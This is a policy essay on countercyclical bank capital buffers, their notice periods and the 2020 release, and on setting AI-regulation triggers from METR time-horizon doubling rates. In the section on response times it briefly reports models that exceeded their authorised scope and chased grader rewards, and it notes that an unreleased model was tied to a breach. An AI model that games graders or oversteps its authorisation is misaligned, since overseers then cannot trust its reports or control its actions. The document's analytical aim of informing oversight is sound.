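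The second British case arose from a review of the whole structure of capital requirements, not from a warning about risk. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meeting* (2019), the Committee decided after this review that the buffer should be around 2% in standard conditions, up from around 1%. It judged domestic risks, leaving aside Brexit, to be at a standard level. Twelve weeks later, the pandemic led it to cut the rate to zero instead.

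When the pandemic hit, three authorities in continental Europe were reaching the end of their notice periods. The National Bank of Belgium decided in June 2019 on an increase it described as purely preventive, then released it in full on 10 March 2020, before any bank had to meet it. Germany's 0.25% buffer never took effect either.

France had got further, with 0.25% in force since July 2019. Couaillier, Idier and Scalone (2019), economists in the Banque de France's financial stability department, had defended the French increases by arguing that the buffer had done no harm in countries that had activated it and gave them a new instrument to use in a crisis. The claim about harm came from staff who worked on the policy and covers a period without a severe downturn. The pandemic tested the claim about crises within a year. The High Council for Financial Stability (HCSF), which sets the French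 rate, published its cut to zero on 1 April 2020, effective the next day, according to its page *The High Council for Financial Stability*. The second French increase had been due that month.

A shorter notice period would have helped in some of these cases. With six months less notice, the Belgian, German and French increases would have been in force before March 2020. Both British increases would still have been pending, since the shocks arrived about three months after the announcements. The amounts gained would have been small because the rates were low. The Brussels Times put the whole Belgian buffer at €1 billion.

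An authority could also leave a pending increase in place. On 15 April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2020), signed a regulation that still set a buffer rate to apply from 1 January 2021.

### The release of 2020

The cuts came far faster than the increases. Share prices around the world began to fall sharply on 19 February 2020, and the Financial Policy Committee cut the British rate 19 days later, four days before its next scheduled meeting. The committee considered the buffer guide, as the law requires, but the guide did not change its view. Norway acted on 13 March and left room for a further cut. According to *Countercyclical capital buffer reduced* (2020), a notice from the financial supervisor Finanstilsynet, the Ministry of Finance lowered the requirement from 2.5% to 1%.

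BaFin explained that credit data could not guide the cut because they predated the shock, which was a few weeks old. The latest standard credit gap was for the third quarter of 2019 and gave a buffer guide of 1.26%, while the German version was for the fourth quarter and gave zero. BaFin relied instead on measures available almost immediately, such as the cost of insuring against default by German banks and a monthly index of financial stress.

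BaFin also considered keeping the 0.25% buffer and letting banks draw on it temporarily. It thought this would make sense if the stress were very short or affected only a few banks, but it expected neither. German law allows changes only in steps of a quarter point, so the smallest possible cut was the whole buffer.

Estimates of the capital freed by the cuts depend on what is included. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meetings* (2020) puts the British release at £23 billion, measured from the planned rate of 2% down to zero. Only 1% was in force, so about half of the £23 billion was capital that regulators had not yet required banks to hold. For the euro area, the ECB (2020) reported that national authorities had freed more than €20 billion, a figure that covers several kinds of buffer.

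Of the five countries, Norway had a 2.5% buffer in place when the pandemic struck, Britain 1%, France 0.25%, and Belgium and Germany none. All five could cut their buffers within weeks, so they differed mainly in how large a buffer they had in place, which depended on decisions made a year or more earlier.

In December 2019 the Bank of England estimated that cutting the buffer from 2% to zero could preserve up to £500 billion of capacity to lend to households and businesses. In March 2020 it estimated that releasing the same amount of capital, £23 billion, could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses alone. The first figure is higher because it includes mortgages, which generally count for less in risk-weighted assets than business loans do, so a pound of capital supports more of them. Both figures are upper limits on the extra lending banks could do without breaching their requirements.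 Even the lower one was 13 times British banks' net lending to businesses in 2019.

It is harder to tell whether the release led banks to lend more, because so much else changed in the same weeks. The Bank of England offered cheap funding to banks that increased their lending, especially to small firms. With the Treasury, it also offered finance directly to large companies, which left banks more room for smaller borrowers. Supervisors told banks not to raise dividends. In the euro area, the ECB relaxed its own requirements for individual banks. A rise in lending after March 2020 could come from any of these, or from companies drawing on credit that banks had already promised them. British companies had about £260 billion of such undrawn credit.

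The release should have mattered most to banks close to the point where limits on payouts begin. A bank far above it could lend whether the requirement was 1% or zero. Major British banks had Tier 1 capital, the better-quality part of their capital, of about 17.5% of risk-weighted assets. In the Bank's 2019 stress test, all seven participating lenders stayed above the required level through a simulated recession more severe overall than the global financial crisis, though in aggregate they would have fallen short without cutting dividends and bonuses. On this evidence the large banks could probably have kept lending without the release, though at their shareholders' expense. Comparing banks near the limit with banks far from it would therefore give a better estimate of the release's effect than comparing total lending before and after.

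The notice rule also made the release more useful, because banks knew that the requirement could not return immediately. In March 2020 the Financial Policy Committee announced that it expected to keep the rate at zero for at least a year, and noted that with the usual notice no increase could take effect before March 2022. BaFin gave German banks a shorter assurance, saying it expected no increase before 2021 but reserving the right to change its mind. Even if it had suddenly decided to raise the rate, German banks would still have had a year's notice.

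The notice rule also slowed the rebuilding of the buffer. In December 2020 the Committee extended its guidance and said it expected to hold the rate at zero until at least the end of 2021, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2020). With twelve months' notice, the earliest an increase could take effect was the last quarter of 2022. The pace of increases would depend on how quickly banks could rebuild capital while still lending.

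### The increase due in December 2022

In December 2021 the Committee decided to raise the rate from zero to 1% on 13 December 2022, Financial Institutions News reported. The Committee expected to decide in the second quarter of 2022 on a further rise to 2%, which would take effect a year later. When the 1% rate took effect, Britain would have gone two years and nine months without a buffer to release in a second shock.

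During 2022 the outlook worsened, and critics complained that the increase would take effect in a downturn. Long notice creates this risk, because an authority announces an increase when the economy is recovering and banks have to comply a year later, whatever the conditions. If they respond to a downturn by lending less, the buffer makes the downturn worse.

An announced increase does not bind the authority. The Committee had withdrawn one in 2016 and another in 2020, each time with immediate effect, and could have done so again. The disagreement is about when a worsening outlook justifies a withdrawal. In 2016 and 2020 the Committee was responding to sudden shocks that threatened to make banks cut lending at once, and it wanted to act before losses appeared. The case is weaker for a slowdown that everyone expects, particularly if banks have spent the year preparing and already hold the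 capital. The increase then changes little for them, and it gives the authority a buffer to release if the downturn is worse than expected.

The critics have a stronger point about banks that leave their preparations to the last months, because those banks would have to find the capital just as profits fall. The argument therefore depends on whether banks adjust at the announcement or at the deadline. Regulators have mostly assumed the answer rather than measured it. The Bank of England let the 1% rate take effect on the planned date.

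## Working out how much notice an AI trigger needs

Credit grows slowly compared with AI capabilities. Between mid-2004 and the 2007 crisis, the British credit-to-GDP ratio rose by roughly 6% a year, a pace that would have doubled it in about eleven years. METR's time horizon for AI models has doubled every three to seven months, depending on the period and the set of tasks. An authority that gives AI developers a year's notice therefore has to set its trigger well below the level that worries it.

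### The formula

Suppose a capability doubles every D months, so that after t months it has grown by a factor of 2<sup>t/D</sup>. Call the dangerous level H and the whole response time, from measurement to compliance, R. The trigger has to fire R months before capability reaches H. During those months capability grows by a factor of 2<sup>R/D</sup>, so

trigger level = H / 2<sup>R/D</sup>

If the time horizon doubles every 4 months and the response takes 12 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 8 before the response is complete. To be ready for models that can complete 16-hour tasks, the authority has to start responding when models can complete 2-hour tasks.

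The table gives the factor for three doubling times. In March 2025 METR published a doubling time of about 7 months for its series since 2019. The 4-month doubling time is close to the 131 days METR found in January 2026 for models since 2023, and 89 days is METR's figure for models since 2024.

| Doubling time | Response time 3 months | 12 months | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 35 |
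| 4 months | 1.7 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| 89 days | 2.0 | 17 | about 300 | about 5,000 |

The Basel Committee set the gap's lower threshold to give two to three years' warning. With a 4-month doubling time, a trigger would have to be set at 15 minutes to give two years' warning of 16-hour tasks, and at just under 2 minutes to give three. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so a 2-minute trigger would have fired by then at the latest. Developers would have had to design safeguards for models whose abilities they could only guess at.

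Equal multiples of the time horizon are also not equally hard to achieve at the short end of the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, and found that difficulty barely changes for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trigger at 15 minutes would be a poor guide to when models with 16-hour horizons will arrive.

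The factor depends heavily on the doubling time, D. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives a 12-month factor between 5 and 11. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to its larger task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the 12-month factor from 10 to 17.

If the authority assumes the wrong doubling time, its lead changes in proportion:

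actual lead = planned lead × (true doubling time / assumed doubling time)

An authority that planned for 12 months' notice and assumed a doubling time of 7 months would get just under 7 months' notice if the true doubling time were 4 months. If it assumed 4 months and the true figure were 7, it would get 21 months' notice, and developers would have to maintain the safeguards for nine months longer than planned. Where the harm would be much larger than the cost of the safeguards, the authority should assume a doubling time near the short end of the plausible range.

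### Testing the formula on METR's record

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a value of "at least 16 hours", and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Nobody has shown that 16 hours is a dangerous level. It is an example here of a level that someone designing a trigger in 2025 might have wanted a year's notice of.

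METR has two estimates for several models, an older one from the task set it used until January 2026 and a newer one from a larger set. An authority acting in 2025 would have had only the older estimates.

| Doubling time assumed | Trigger | Estimates used | First model to reach the trigger | Trigger fires | Lead before 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 hours | Newer | o3 (121 minutes) | 16 April 2025 | nearly 13 months |
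| 4 months | 2 hours | Older | GPT-5 (138 minutes) | 6 August 2025 | 9 months |
| 7 months | 4.9 hours | Newer | Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | 19 December 2025 | about 4½ months |
| 7 months | 4.9 hours | Older, until METR replaced them | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29 January 2026 | just over 3 months |

With the newer estimates and a 4-month doubling time, the formula gives almost exactly the intended year of notice. But both inputs rely on hindsight. In April 2025 the published doubling time was 7 months, and METR's older estimate for o3 was 94 minutes, well short of the trigger. An authority using the figures available then would have had the three months shown in the last row. Counting from Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 rather than from METR's measurement gives between five and six months.

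The last row also shows how much delay a strict threshold can cause. METR's older estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes and the trigger was 293, so an authority that insisted on a clear crossing would have waited another six weeks for the new estimate. It would have done better to treat any estimate within the margin of error as a crossing.

Later corrections could change the dates again. On 3 March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curve linking task length to success. The fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would take Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, below the 7-month trigger. The first model above the trigger would then have been GPT-5.2, which METR added to its chart on 4 February, three months before Mythos Preview. METR first estimated GPT-5.2's horizon at about 6.6 hours, which would still be more than 5 hours after a 20% cut.

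The intervals are wide enough to make any of these dates doubtful. METR's newer interval for o3 runs from 74 to 201 minutes, and its interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729, which includes the 4.9-hour trigger (294 minutes). METR (2026), in a post on the limits of its measure, put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction and could not say whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours, which is below the trigger, or 6.5, which is above it.

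If estimates are off by a factor of m, the date a trigger fires moves by D × log<sub>2</sub>(m) months, where D is the doubling time in months. If estimates are half the true value, the trigger fires one doubling time late, which is 7 months at the slowest of the three paces and 3 at the fastest. Measurement error shifts the date less when progress is fast, but a long response time matters more. A designer can allow for estimates that are half the true value by halving the trigger threshold.

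One advantage of long notice is that the trigger can be set at a shorter task length, which METR measures better. Of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, it had timed people on only 5 and estimated how long the others take. The upper end of o3's interval is 1.7 times the central estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12, so the upper end is more than five times the estimate.

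ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the authority reads both the dangerous level and the trigger off METR's scale, an error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out, because the formula uses only the ratio between the two. If the dangerous level comes from elsewhere, such as an expert's judgement that an attack takes a skilled person two days, the full error carries into the ratio.

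Models also improve in steps, while the formula treats growth as smooth. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon more than twice as long. At a 4-month doubling time, a jump of that size from just below the trigger would use up nearly five months of lead.

METR's later work allows a rough second test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If the doubling time is 4 months, a trigger meant to give a year's warning of 40-hour models would be set at 5 hours. METR's re-estimate of January 2026 put Opus 4.5 above that level, about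 seven months before OpenAI began releasing Astra and ten months before METR's update. The warning again falls short of a year, though METR changed its tasks between the two measurements and the Astra figure is second-hand.

### Whether the pace will hold

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same throughout the response time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives reason to doubt that. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

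The cause of the acceleration is disputed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The cause matters less than the speed to an authority that has already announced a requirement. If the pace of progress doubled on the day the trigger fired, a planned lead of 12 months would shrink to 6. The lead would be about 9 months at 1.3 times the old pace and 4 months at 3 times.

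A designer who expects steady acceleration can add up the doublings one at a time. Suppose the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three take 4, 3.6 and 3.24 months, which leaves time in the year for about 40% of the fourth. Capability then grows by a factor of 10.5 over the year instead of 8, so the trigger that gives a year's notice of 16-hour tasks moves from 2 hours to about an hour and a half.

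Naam's main argument, however, is that METR's chart overstates how well models do real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas real research is messier. He calculates that on real tasks inside AI companies, models succeed 80% of the time only when the task would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 at Google. The task lengths predicted from benchmark scores are more than 30 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If the harm depends on reliable work of this kind, a trigger based on METR's chart would fire much too early.

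The result is different at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its November 2026 update on its own use of AI, estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at those success rates more than doubled in seven months.

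The success rate used to set the trigger should depend on the harm. A company that hands its research over to AI needs reliability, so Naam's 80% is a sensible standard. An attacker can try again, and five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, give an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A cyber trigger should therefore follow the faster growth at low success rates.

### How long responses have taken

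OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after warning that it could not rule out the Critical level (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The company had treated a model as High in cyber capability since February, so it took 27 days to strengthen existing safeguards.

A release date also doesn't show that the problem is solved. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, but thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it tended to pursue what an automated grader would reward and to do more than it was asked, and wrote that it "seems pretty misaligned to me". That is one reviewer's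 opinion, but it is a reason not to assume that OpenAI fixed the problem in two months.

Staffing may be a better guide to how fast a company can build new safeguards. OpenAI reports that the researcher time it documented for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. At that pace, effort doubles about every ten months, which is longer than any of the three doubling times for capability. Safeguards may not improve in proportion to effort.

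Measurement takes time as well. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and often longer. Epoch AI dates Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, and METR added it to its chart on 3 February, eleven weeks later. A deep review takes longer, and METR staff had worked on the Anthropic assessment for several months. Companies also use new models internally before release, so public measurements can trail the most capable models by more than the time the measurement takes.

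Legislation is slower. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most capable AI models, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act became law in June 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to follow in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

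The table converts these times into doublings, with two bank examples for comparison.

| Response | Time | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months | Growth at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: warning about Astra to release | 27 days | 0.1 | 0.2 | ×1.2 |
| METR: Gemini 3 Pro's release to published horizon | 11 weeks | 0.4 | 0.6 | ×1.6 |
| Bank buffer: usual notice | 12 months | 1.7 | 3.0 | ×8 |
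| RAISE Act: signing to effect | just over 12 months | 1.8 | 3.1 | ×9 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models: signing to effect | under 14 months | 1.9 | 3.4 | ×11 |
| Germany's first buffer: latest data to requirement | 18 months | 2.6 | 4.5 | ×23 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses: signing to first postponed date | 42 months | 5.9 | 10.4 | about ×1,400 |

Legal delays matter most for a safeguard that needs a new law. Once a law containing a trigger is in force, the response can be much faster. Under the AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission after it crosses the computation threshold. Avoiding legal delays of a year or more is a strong reason for legislators to write triggers before anyone knows when they will be met.

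### What to do when growth outruns notice

With a year's notice and a 4-month doubling time, every model with a horizon between 2 and 16 hours sets off the trigger. In METR's record, that includes GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If the danger begins at 16 hours, developers would be paying for safeguards on several generations of harmless models. An authority can reduce that cost by shortening the response time, but each way of doing so has drawbacks. The table assumes that the dangerous level is 16 hours and that its response times are achievable.

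| Option | Response time | Trigger level | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a year's notice | 12 months | 2 hours | Safeguards on harmless models |
| Shorten the notice | 3 months | 9.5 hours | Unprepared developers must withhold models |
| Impose an interim limit | 2 weeks | 14.8 hours | Lost use of the model while the limit lasts |
| Require safeguards beforehand | 1 month | 13.5 hours | Spending on safeguards that may never be needed |

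A published schedule of rising requirements doesn't fit the table, because developers know each step long before it applies.

**Shorter notice** is the simplest change. A developer that cannot finish its safeguards in three months has to hold the model back, much as a bank without time to retain profits has to lend less. Shorter notice also raises the trigger to a level where measurements are least reliable. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes on all its tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks whose solutions are public, and METR considers either choice reasonable. Only the first figure would set off a 9.5-hour trigger. Halving the trigger to allow for this uncertainty would lower it to under 5 hours and undo much of that increase.

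**An interim limit** stops the danger from growing while developers prepare. A developer could keep running its existing models but could not release a more capable one until its safeguards were ready. The limit has to apply from the day of the announcement, without the usual notice. BaFin cut the German buffer without consultation on the grounds that the cut infringed nobody's rights, but a ban on releasing a product may well infringe somebody's. Legislators would have to authorise the limit in advance and give developers a quick way to challenge it.

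The cost of such a limit rises with its length. In the earlier example, the measure would prevent half of a $50 billion harm. If the limit costs $100 million a month, a three-month limit is worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds 1.2%, and a twelve-month limit only if it exceeds 4.8%. A limit on releases also doesn't cover models inside the company, such as the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach. It doesn't bind developers in other countries either, and their models go on improving.

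**A published schedule** sets out several steps in advance, each with its own safeguards and tied to a date or a level of capability. Dates are easier to plan for, but they stop matching AI progress if its pace changes. A schedule written for a 7-month doubling time allows for the time horizon to grow 11-fold in two years. If the doubling time is 4 months, the horizon grows 64-fold, and the safeguards in force would suit a horizon about a sixth as long as the real one. Legislators can also move dates, as the EU did. Steps tied to capability keep up with progress but may come very close together. The newer estimates put the 2-hour and 16-hour levels less than 13 months apart, so a schedule with a step at each doubling would have brought in three new sets of safeguards within about a year.

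**Safeguards built beforehand** move most of the response time to before the trigger. OpenAI has proposed a version of this, in which developers show adequate safeguards before they cross each threshold. Its experience with Astra suggests that a prepared developer can act within weeks. Money spent on them may be wasted if the capability arrives late or in a different form. A developer can also overstate its readiness, so an independent party has to test the safeguards against the best current model before anyone needs them. Some safeguards could stay on, as a positive neutral buffer does.

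If developers build safeguards beforehand, setting the trigger depends far less on knowing the doubling time than it does with a year's notice. With a one-month response, the trigger factor is 1.1 at a 7-month doubling time and 1.3 at an 89-day doubling time. With a year's notice, it is 3.3 and 17. Building beforehand also means that an interim limit can be a fallback for a developer whose safeguards fail the test, and it would last only until the safeguards are repaired.

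## How regulators used their discretion, and why many now keep a buffer in normal times

The calculations so far assume that an authority acts when its indicator crosses the threshold. Bank regulators don't have to, because guided discretion lets them depart from the buffer guide if they explain why. Most of them set rates that bore little relation to the guide.

### What the rules require

The Basel Committee wrote in 2010 that the guide "does not need to play a dominant role", though authorities should not ignore it. They may give more weight to other indicators, or build extra guides that fit their own financial systems. The common guide gives banks and foreign regulators something to compare a decision with, so an authority that keeps the rate at zero when the guide is 1.5% is expected to explain why.

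European law also requires each authority to publish its guide every quarter. In 2014 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for risks to the whole financial system, made a recommendation for countries that the standard gap suits badly. Their authorities should calculate a second gap, base the guide on whichever fits better, and publish both.

Foreign banks must also meet the host country's rate, an arrangement called reciprocity. The host authority tells other countries' authorities its rate, but each bank's home authority still enforces it, so no power passes from one country to another.

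The obligation to match another country's buffer rate stops at 2.5%. This limit matters because Bank of England analysis suggests that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007, according to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024). If Britain had set 4%, a foreign bank lending there without a British subsidiary could have held a buffer of only 2.5% on those loans, unless its home authority chose to match the full rate. Döme and Sigmund note that no country in the European Economic Area had set a rate above 2.5% by the end of 2023, so the limit had not been tested there.

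### How often they followed the guide

*The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020), a survey for Norway's central bank, compares 33 advanced economies: the 27 EU members, Britain, Norway, Iceland, Australia, Hong Kong and the United States. By the end of 2019, 15 had announced a rate above zero, and 8 of the 15 had announced 2% or more. The other 18 had never used the buffer.

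Worldwide the share was much lower. *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, an International Monetary Fund paper (Miettinen and Nier, 2025), counts some 85 jurisdictions that had introduced rules for the buffer. Only 17 had a positive rate when the pandemic arrived, and for some of those the increase was still pending.

The table combines the two sources and sorts the 15 users, plus Finland, by how their rates compared with the guide between 2014 and early 2020. The percentages are the rates they had announced by the start of the pandemic.

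| Rate compared with the guide | Countries |
|---|---|
| Above it, with a large negative gap | Belgium 0.5%, Bulgaria 1.5%, Denmark 2%, Iceland 2%, Ireland 1%, Lithuania 1%, United Kingdom 2% |
| Below it at some point | Czech Republic 2%, Finland 0%, France 0.5%, Germany 0.25%, Hong Kong 2%, Sweden 2.5% |
| Neither pattern reported | Luxembourg 0.5%, Norway 2.5%, Slovakia 2% |

Nearly half of the countries that used the buffer did so while the guide was at zero, and six did not use it when the guide was positive. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer found only a few cases where the buffer rate matched the guide. Most came early in a build-up, and even then the authority used other evidence to justify the decision.

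Several authorities changed the measure to suit their economies. About half of the 33 also calculate a gap with a narrower definition of credit, often because those figures arrive sooner or go back further. Ireland replaces GDP with a modified measure of national income because multinational companies distort Irish GDP. Norway leaves out oil and gas extraction. Hungary raised the lower threshold from 2 points to 4.

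Hong Kong went further and built the release into its formula. It calculates a guide from two gaps (credit to GDP and property prices to rents) and a ceiling from two signs of stress (the interest rates banks charge each other and the rate at which loans are going bad). The official reference rate is the lower of the two. In a boom the gaps set the rate, and when stress appears the ceiling lowers it. Slovakia scores each of 13 indicators from 1 to 9 against its own history and averages the scores. The Czech central bank weights its indicators by how well they predict loan losses.

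Most national frameworks give little guidance on lowering the buffer when risk fades without a crisis, and no regulator had done so by 2020. Hungary's framework is an exception. Because a mistaken cut would take a year to reverse, its central bank requires, among other things, that before a cut credit growth has fallen for three quarters in a row and its index of financial stress has stayed below a set level for three months.

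### Full compliance with a guide that few followed

European authorities use their discretion under an "act or explain" rule, so each must either follow the ESRB's recommendations or justify not doing so. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2024) graded 31 authorities for compliance from 2017 to 2022. Seven assessors worked from the authorities' own submissions, and none graded their own institution. The report found 28 authorities fully compliant and the other three, Liechtenstein, Slovenia and Sweden, largely compliant. All but one authority calculated the standard gap every quarter.

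Authorities lost marks mostly over publication. Only 19 of the 31 fully met the recommendation on build-up indicators, mainly because some monitored the indicators without publishing them. The grades measure procedure, so an authority can earn the top grade while setting a rate far from the buffer guide. The ESRB noted the credit-to-GDP gap's "diminishing prominence" since its previous assessment.

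Döme and Sigmund measured how far decisions had departed from the guide. Using quarterly data for the 27 EU members, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023, they regressed each announced rate on the guide two quarters earlier, since credit data arrive late. If authorities had followed the guide, the rate would have been about one point higher for each extra point in the guide, giving a coefficient close to 1. The estimated coefficient was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.08, so the top of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.13. A four-quarter lag made no difference.

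Part of the reason is that the guide rarely moved. In more than three quarters of the observations the gap was below −5 points, which puts the guide at zero. Over the period, the rates that authorities announced averaged 0.30%, nearly twice the guide's average of 0.16%.

When Döme and Sigmund added a marker for countries with a policy of holding a positive buffer in normal times, the share of variation their model explained rose sharply, to about 44%. Those countries set rates about one percentage point higher than the rest. Some of this is true by definition, because a country with such a policy will tend to have a positive rate. The marker also counts Sweden and Iceland from 2015, although Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer's 2020 survey does not list either as having such a policy, so it may partly pick out countries that already had high rates for other reasons.

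Their conclusion that authorities also disregarded the ESRB's other indicators is too strong. Two-year growth in household lending is significant in three of their six models. In one of these, ten points more growth goes with a buffer rate a quarter of a point higher. The three models show that countries with faster growth in household lending tended to have bigger buffers. They can't show that an authority reacted when lending sped up, because they compare countries with each other rather than each country with its own past.

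Döme and Sigmund also defend the guide, though they found that nobody followed it. If regulators had applied it before 2007, EU banks would have had to hold about €287 billion more capital by the end of 2006. Governments' support for financial institutions cost around €240 billion between 2007 and 2017. The €287 billion is an upper limit because it assumes that banks had no spare capital to meet the requirement. Comparing the totals also treats capital in one country as if it could absorb losses in another. Germany, where the gap gave no warning of the crisis, is not on their list of countries with a positive guide.

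### The United States

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) finalised its buffer rule in 2016. The rule covers banks with more than $250 billion of assets or more than $10 billion of foreign exposures, and the Fed has never raised the rate above zero, according to the trade newspaper American Banker. The Fed kept the rate at zero in an early decision (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed Again Keeps Countercyclical Capital Buffer at Zero*, 2017), and its board voted for zero again in December 2020 (regreport.info, *Fed keeps big banks' capital buffer (CCyB) requirement at 0%*, 2020). There is no sign of an increase since. In March 2026 American regulators proposed changes to their capital rules. The Fed's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) describes the changes as streamlining the Basel III requirements, the standardized approach and the surcharge on the largest banks.

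The Fed's 0% rate was consistent with the guide, because the American gap was well below zero for most of the 2010s. The Fed and the Bank of England differed in the rate they set for normal conditions. The United States was the only country in the Norges Bank survey to state that a rate of 0% reflects system-wide vulnerabilities at or near their usual level. The Bank of England's standard rate for the same conditions was 1%, later 2%.

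When the American rate is zero, foreign authorities are not obliged to require their banks to hold a buffer against American loans, though they may. If these rules had applied in 2006 and the Fed had set a rate of zero, a German bank buying American mortgages would have needed a buffer against them only if the German authority had concluded that the Fed was wrong about American credit.

### Why so many kept the rate at zero

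One explanation is that stress tests already serve the buffer's purpose. In the United States, the Federal Reserve estimates each year how much capital large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and uses the estimate to set each bank's stress capital buffer, which is at least 2.5%. It makes the recession more severe when the economy is strong. Its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) gives this countercyclical design as one reason the 2026 scenario was more severe and projected loan losses were higher than a year earlier.

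A harsher stress test doesn't reliably raise capital requirements, though. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) kept every existing stress capital buffer at its 2025 level until 2027, while the Fed revises its models in response to public comments. The harsher test therefore raised no bank's requirement in 2026, and with the countercyclical buffer at zero, neither instrument responded to that year's growth in lending. Britain runs demanding stress tests and still uses the countercyclical buffer, so the tests alone don't make the buffer redundant.

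Stress tests may also appeal to officials because making a test's scenario harsher has a similar effect to raising the buffer but draws less attention. Raising the buffer means announcing publicly that banks must hold more capital because credit is growing too fast. Thiemann (2024), in *From the Global to the Local*, followed three central banks and found that they often built their early warnings of financial trouble into the design of stress tests. This let policymakers act against a boom at their own discretion without openly exposing themselves to a political fight.

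Miettinen and Nier also emphasise politics. Asking for more capital in good times attracts opposition from banks and politicians, and the authority has to prove a danger that nobody can yet see. Döme and Sigmund offer some indirect evidence. In countries where banks don't help to pay for their own supervision, rates were about 0.4 to 0.6 points higher. But there are only seven such countries, and the same authorities departed further from the guide when it was positive, which would be surprising if banks' influence were the main reason for ignoring it. Elected politicians don't always avoid the buffer, either. Government ministers set the rate in Denmark, Norway and Poland, and by 2020 Denmark and Norway had some of the highest rates.

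The gap probably accounts for most of the inaction. Miettinen and Nier report that policymakers in many countries felt unable to act while the gap was deeply negative, even though they were free to. The guide was meant to stop officials from doing too little in a boom, but after 2008 it often gave them a reason to do nothing. Seven countries overrode it, but overriding a published zero takes some confidence, and political risk makes that confidence harder to find. The data cannot separate the effect of the gap from the effect of political risk.

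### The case for abolishing the buffer

A column in American Banker argues that American regulators should scrap the countercyclical buffer. It applies only to the largest banks, while the trouble may lie elsewhere, and Fed supervisors can already order any bank to hold more capital. The column also argues that the Fed will always find a reason to delay an increase, because raising the buffer officially signals above-normal risk and markets would react badly. It favors raising the floor of the stress capital buffer instead, which would reach more banks. That idea came from Randal Quarles, a former Fed vice chair for supervision.

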